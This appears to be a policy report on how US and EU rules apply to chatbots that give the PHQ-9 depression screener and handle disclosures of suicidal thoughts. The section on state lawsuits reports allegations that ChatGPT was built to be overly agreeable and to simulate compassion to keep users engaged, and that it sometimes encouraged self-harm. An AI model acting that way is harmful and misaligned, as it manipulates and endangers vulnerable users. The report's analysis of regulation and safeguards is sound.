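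The agency's idea of a diagnostic device is also broad, and includes software that helps assess or monitor a patient even if it never gives a diagnosis. In the transcript of the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee Meeting* (2025), Jay Gupta of the FDA says that the relevant data can include standardised assessments completed by patients. He lists a missed or delayed crisis, including suicide, among the main risks. A chatbot built to give the PHQ-9 fits this description of a diagnostic device well.

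According to the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025), the chair, Ami Bhatt, opened the meeting by explaining that it would not focus on "broadly available generative AI platforms". This excluded ChatGPT and its competitors, the chatbots that people use most. Several speakers brought them up anyway, including two researchers who presented evidence that general-purpose models can respond unsafely to prompts about suicide.

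Most of the committee's advice on suicidal thoughts concerned a hypothetical chatbot that a doctor prescribes to an adult with diagnosed depression who has refused therapy. The FDA (2025) had asked which safeguards such a product would need, giving self-harm alerts as an example. Members wanted the patient and clinician to agree in advance on a plan for worsening symptoms. They also suggested a "single tap" button for reaching further support, including emergency services where appropriate. They wanted researchers running trials to count the dangers that the chatbot missed (false negatives).

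A general-purpose assistant could easily copy the button, but the plan is harder to copy because there is no clinician with whom the user could have agreed on one. The assistant could help the user write a personal safety plan, which is useful but doesn't commit anyone else to act.

The FDA then asked about a version that people could buy without a prescription and that would diagnose and treat depression by itself. This part of the committee's discussion is the closest to the case of a chatbot that answers "am I depressed?", though a screening result is less definite than a diagnosis. Members considered the non-prescription version much riskier. They thought it would have to rule out other illnesses, judge severity and detect suicidal thoughts, and that AI systems could not do so reliably. Language models have improved since then, so the members' doubts about what AI can assess through conversation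 may already be out of date. But some physical causes of low mood can't be identified without a blood test, which a chatbot can't perform.

One member, the psychiatrist Wayne Goodman, asked Caroline Pearson, whose institute evaluates digital health products, whether studies that combined software with human care had put the PHQ-9 inside the chatbot or given it separately. He asked because item 9, the question about suicide, has implications for safety. Pearson replied that practice varied, but that patients usually completed the questionnaire alone on a screen. The exchange suggests that researchers have paid more attention to the PHQ-9 as a measure of improvement than to what happens when someone scores 3 on item 9.

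Therabot, an experimental therapy chatbot from Dartmouth, shows how much staffing a careful trial can involve. Its developer, Nicholas Jacobson, told the committee that a classifier looked for signs of crisis and offered ways to get help, while staff reviewed every message in near real time and assessed risk when necessary. Participants' symptoms improved considerably. Because the trial tested the chatbot together with its staff, a company that released the software alone could not assume it would be as safe.

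Human oversight can also be ineffective. Omer Liran, another psychiatrist on the committee, asked how a regulator could stop companies from meeting such a requirement with too few people. Chase Chick, who heads an app company that uses licensed counsellors, answered that the rules should require enough professionals for the number of users and hold those professionals accountable. Brooke Trainum of the American Psychiatric Association added that clinicians often ignore frequent alerts. Because item 9 produces so many false alarms, staff may stop checking alerts if a service sends every positive answer to the same inbox as emergencies.

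### What the FDA has done since

By the time of the meeting, the FDA had authorised more than 1,200 devices that use AI, none of them for mental health, and fewer than twenty digital mental health devices without AI. In September 2026, MedTech Dive reported that no medical device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way.

The agency's main step since the meeting has been to publish a discussion paper in August 2026 on devices that use generative AI and invite comments until 19 October (FDA, 2026). *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* reports that patients, health providers and companies submitted hundreds of comments (Reuter, 2026). The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* states that the discussion paper is neither guidance nor a change of policy.

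The paper proposes judging risk by how far the software goes, from giving information to acting by itself, and by how bad the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong answer. In a PHQ-9 conversation, an error about appetite might move the score by a point, whereas a missed disclosure about suicide could lead to a death. A developer would therefore have to design and test the response to item 9 as a high-risk function, even if the rest of the questionnaire counts as low risk.

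*FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), by the law firm Covington, points out several gaps in the FDA's paper. The most important one for chatbots is that the FDA doesn't explain which functions count as medical devices. It also doesn't specify how much evidence each level of risk requires. Covington notes that the FDA published a similar paper on AI devices in 2019 and that the main guidance took years to follow, so formal rules for generative AI may still be several steps away.

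The paper is also relevant to a clinic that builds a screener on another company's model. The FDA expects the manufacturer to evaluate the finished product, whoever made the underlying model, and asks how manufacturers can detect and respond to a model update. It also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale if the company monitors it closely afterwards. That approach is reasonable for errors that a clinic can see and correct, but a poor one for missed suicide risk, because the company may learn about a miss only after someone has been hurt, or may never learn of it if the user stops using the product.

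### The Illinois ban on AI therapy

American states have moved faster than the FDA. In August 2025, Illinois passed the strictest of the early laws, the Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act. It allows only licensed professionals to provide or advertise therapy in the state, and it bars companies from using an AI system to provide therapy instead. The state can fine offenders up to $10,000 per violation.

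The act defines therapy broadly, as services to diagnose, treat or improve someone's mental health. It exempts religious counselling, peer support, and self-help or educational materials that are open to the public and don't purport to offer therapy. It doesn't mention screening questionnaires, so lawyers could argue either way about whether a scored PHQ-9 counts as therapy.

There is a fairly good case for treating a chatbot's screening questionnaire as exempt educational material. The PHQ-9 is free and public, it doesn't diagnose, and a magazine could print its questions and scoring table. A chatbot that shows the original form, adds up the points and advises the user to see a professional does little more than the magazine would.

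On the other hand, the act covers services to diagnose, and clinicians use the PHQ-9 as part of making a diagnosis. Unlike a printed form, a chatbot can rephrase the questions, interpret vague replies and tell the user that their answers show moderate depression, which comes close to what a therapist does in a first appointment. The more it then discusses why the user feels this way and what to do about it, the weaker its claim to be educational.

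A link to the form is therefore the safest choice in Illinois, and a fixed form with a short explanation is probably acceptable too. A free-flowing interview that ends in a conclusion about the user's mental health is the hardest to defend.

The act may restrict a clinic's chatbot more than a company's. Licensed professionals may use AI for administrative work and some supporting tasks, but they may not let it communicate therapeutically with clients or detect emotions or mental states. A clinic's chatbot that asked the PHQ-9 conversationally might count as communicating therapeutically, and one that inferred depression from ordinary messages might count as detecting mental states. The clinic could give patients an ordinary electronic form instead. But a clinic can phone a patient after a worrying answer, which a general-purpose assistant can't do, so a rule that discouraged clinics more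 than companies would discourage screening where it is safer.

### Suicide protocols in other states

Nevada's 2025 law is narrower. It bars companies from claiming that an AI system can provide professional mental health care, and from offering one specifically programmed to do what a person would need a licence to do. Like Illinois's law, it allows self-help products that don't claim to be professional care. A general-purpose assistant isn't specifically programmed for therapy, so its maker has a good defence unless it advertises the assistant for that purpose.

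Utah also legislated in 2025, but it regulates mental health chatbots instead of banning them. The chatbots must tell users that they are AI, and their makers may not sell users' health information. The law covers a chatbot if its supplier presents it as able to provide therapy or help manage a mental health condition, or if a reasonable person would believe that it can. It exempts tools that only deliver scripted exercises or only analyse what someone writes in order to connect them with a human therapist. A chatbot that gave the PHQ-9 solely to connect people with a human therapist might therefore be exempt.

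Utah also gives suppliers a defence against some legal claims if they file a suitable safety policy with the state and follow it. The policy has to explain how licensed therapists took part in development, how the supplier tests the chatbot, and how it responds in real time when a user is at acute risk of harm. Of the early state laws, this comes closest to requiring clinical governance, although filing a policy is voluntary.

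California and New York have laws on companion chatbots, which sustain a human-like relationship with the user. New York's took effect in November 2025 and California's in January 2026. Both require a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, including a referral to a crisis service. California's definition depends on whether a system can meet someone's social needs over repeated conversations, so an assistant that remembers its users may qualify even if its maker considers it a work tool.

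| State law | Main rule | When a user mentions suicide | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois | Only licensed professionals may provide therapy | No set procedure | Fines up to $10,000 per violation |
| Nevada | Companies may not offer AI as professional mental health care | No set procedure | Fines up to $15,000 per violation |
| Utah | Mental health chatbots must disclose that they are AI | A plan for acute risk, if the company wants the legal defence | Fines up to $2,500 per violation |
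| New York | AI companions must disclose that they are not human | Reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts, and a crisis referral | Penalties up to $15,000 a day |
| California | Companion chatbots need published safety protocols | A crisis referral | Injured users can sue for at least $1,000 per violation |

The only sentence about measurement in California's law requires companies to use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation". It appears in a section on annual reports, which companies must start sending to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention in July 2027 and which must include the number of crisis referrals they made. In that context, the sentence is more naturally read as requiring a tested method for detecting and counting conversations that involve suicidal ideation than as an instruction to give users the C-SSRS. A company could satisfy it with a classifier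 that researchers had checked against expert judgement, without asking users anything.

The annual count of referrals will be hard to interpret. A company that reports a high count may have more suicidal users, a more sensitive detector or more false alarms. The count also won't show whether anybody called the crisis line.

None of these five laws gives the user at 3 a.m. a right to a call from a human. In California and New York, a covered chatbot must direct the user to a crisis service, and a company whose chatbot does this has met its main duty under those states' laws for that conversation. This is a sensible minimum when the chatbot didn't ask about suicide, but it seems too little when the company chose to include item 9, because the company could foresee the answer and could have used the PHQ-8 instead.

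### Minors and emergency contacts

The FDA treats everyone aged 21 or under, including many university students, as a child or adolescent when it reviews devices. Its advisory committee wanted separate designs for different ages, large trials led by specialists, and continuous oversight by a clinician. Members were strongly uncomfortable with any version that young people could use without a clinician. They also recognised that some teenagers can't see a therapist because of stigma or their parents' objections, and that coping tools might help them.

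California's companion chatbot law adds protections for users the company knows are minors, including a reminder at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. These protections don't cover what a company should do with a 15-year-old's questionnaire. The accuracy figures for the standard PHQ-9 come from adults, so the case for a general-purpose assistant scoring it for a teenager is weak.

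A chatbot could alert an emergency contact when no clinic is involved. In September 2025, OpenAI introduced parental controls that can notify a parent when its systems and human reviewers find signs that a teenager is in acute distress. These alerts could save a life in some families, but in others the parent is causing the distress, or the teenager will stop confiding in the chatbot after learning about the alerts.

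Adults can choose their own contact in advance, which avoids part of this difficulty. The system should explain what will trigger a message, ask what the contact may see, let the user change the contact easily, and warn the user that the contact may be asleep. The evidence about item 9 suggests that sending a message after every positive answer would alarm many friends and relatives unnecessarily, while sending one only after the highest answer would miss people who play down their thoughts. A contact can supplement a crisis service but can't replace a trained person.

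### Liability for an answer nobody acts on

American courts generally don't require people to rescue a stranger. But someone who undertakes to protect another person can be liable for doing it carelessly if the carelessness increases the danger or the other person relies on their help. A lawyer could argue that this rule covers a chatbot that asks about suicide, promises to help keep the user safe and then does nothing useful. Linking to another organisation's form looks much less like undertaking to protect someone. Courts have not settled how the rule applies to chatbots.

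A company that offers no questionnaire still faces the question of responsibility, because users disclose suicidal thoughts anyway. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI. Their complaint alleges that the company's systems had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm and that it failed to intervene. OpenAI denied responsibility and said ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. The dispute is partly about whether repeated referrals are enough once a company has detected a danger. A stored answer of "nearly every day" to a screening question about suicidal thoughts would be even clearer evidence of what the company knew.

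State governments are using a different legal theory. On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Iowa, Kansas, Nebraska, West Virginia, Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho and Montana each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. According to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), the states allege that the company designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and to simulate compassion so that users would trust it and stay longer. They also allege that ChatGPT has given dangerous medical advice and sometimes encouraged users to harm themselves or others. Florida had already sued in June.

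These cases rest on consumer protection law (BNN Bloomberg, *Eight U.S. states are suing OpenAI*, 2026), so the states concentrate on what OpenAI told the public about safety and which risks it failed to disclose. They want changes to ChatGPT, penalties and damages. OpenAI points to its parental controls, break reminders and age-appropriate protections, and says it will work with the states on rules for the whole industry. The sums could be large. The suits follow an $18 billion settlement by Meta over children's safety (Levy, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, 2026).

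The suits affect how a company should present a questionnaire, even though they are not about questionnaires. If a company advertises a "clinically validated depression check" but has tested only the paper form, a state could challenge the claim as misleading. The company could much more easily defend "This form can help you decide whether to talk to a professional, and nobody here will see your answers", if it is true.

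Responsibility is harder to divide when several organisations are involved. At the FDA meeting, Melissa Clarkson, the committee's consumer representative, asked whether developers, clinicians or patients would be responsible. Jacobson thought developers should be mainly accountable when their tool directly causes harm. Andrew Trister of the health technology company Verily said that the organisation deploying a tool now usually carries the liability, because technology companies have nothing like malpractice insurance. A clinic that buys a screener should therefore get the division of responsibility in writing, including who pays if the model misreads an answer or an update breaks the alert.

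Michael Abrams of Public Citizen, a consumer group, warned the committee that companies could use FDA authorisation to shield themselves, making it harder for injured people to get compensation. That risk is an argument for setting high standards for authorisation.

New European Union liability rules make it easier to claim compensation for harm caused by defective products, and they count software, including AI, as a product. They apply to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. An injured person must prove that a defect caused the damage, which can include medically recognised harm to mental health, but doesn't need to prove negligence. It would still be difficult to prove that a suicide happened because a chatbot missed an answer.

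### Whether strict rules take help away

Strict rules may take away useful support from people who have no alternative. Someone awake at 3 a.m. who can't afford a therapist and is afraid to phone a stranger may have only a chatbot to talk to. If state fines persuade companies to cut off every conversation about low mood and give a phone number instead, that person loses the conversation and may gain nothing. Jacobson made a similar argument to the FDA committee, saying that large numbers of people already use unregulated models for mental health and that rigid or prescription-only rules could hold back purpose-built tools with better safeguards.

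Companies have an interest in this argument. Derrick Hull of Slingshot AI urged the committee to confirm that generative AI wellness products can remain low risk under existing policy. He said that Ash, the company's chatbot, repeatedly tells users it can't diagnose. But the company has trained the model described earlier to estimate users' PHQ-9 scores. That doesn't by itself make Ash a medical device, but it shows how little now separates wellness products from screening. Diana Zuckerman, who heads the National Center for Health Research, told the committee that the distinction is flawed because a vulnerable user can move quickly from a mild problem to a crisis.

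Critics of looser rules also dispute that any help is better than none. A chatbot that misses a crisis or wrongly reassures someone can leave that person worse off, and people with few alternatives are the least likely to have someone else who would notice that something is wrong. Committee members worried about a two-tier system in which poorer patients get a chatbot while others get a clinician. This concern is serious where a health service might use a chatbot to avoid hiring staff, but weaker for people whom no service would have seen anyway.

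The objection is stronger against rules that discourage conversation than against rules on scoring. If a law stopped assistants from scoring the PHQ-9, users could still complete the free form on another website in three minutes. Even without the score, the German trial of online feedback gives little reason to think they would lose much. But a free form would not replace the conversations users would lose if a law led assistants to avoid discussing depression at all.

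A legislature could protect both groups by basing a product's legal duties on what it does. Any assistant would have to refer users who disclosed suicidal thoughts to a working local crisis service, but it could continue the conversation. A company that chose to ask about suicide would also have to test how its chatbot handles the answers and tell users beforehand whether a person will see them. Only a product that claimed to assess or treat patients would need a responsible clinician and enough staff to follow up. Small developers would find this staffing expensive, but they could avoid the cost by linking to a screening form and making no clinical claims.
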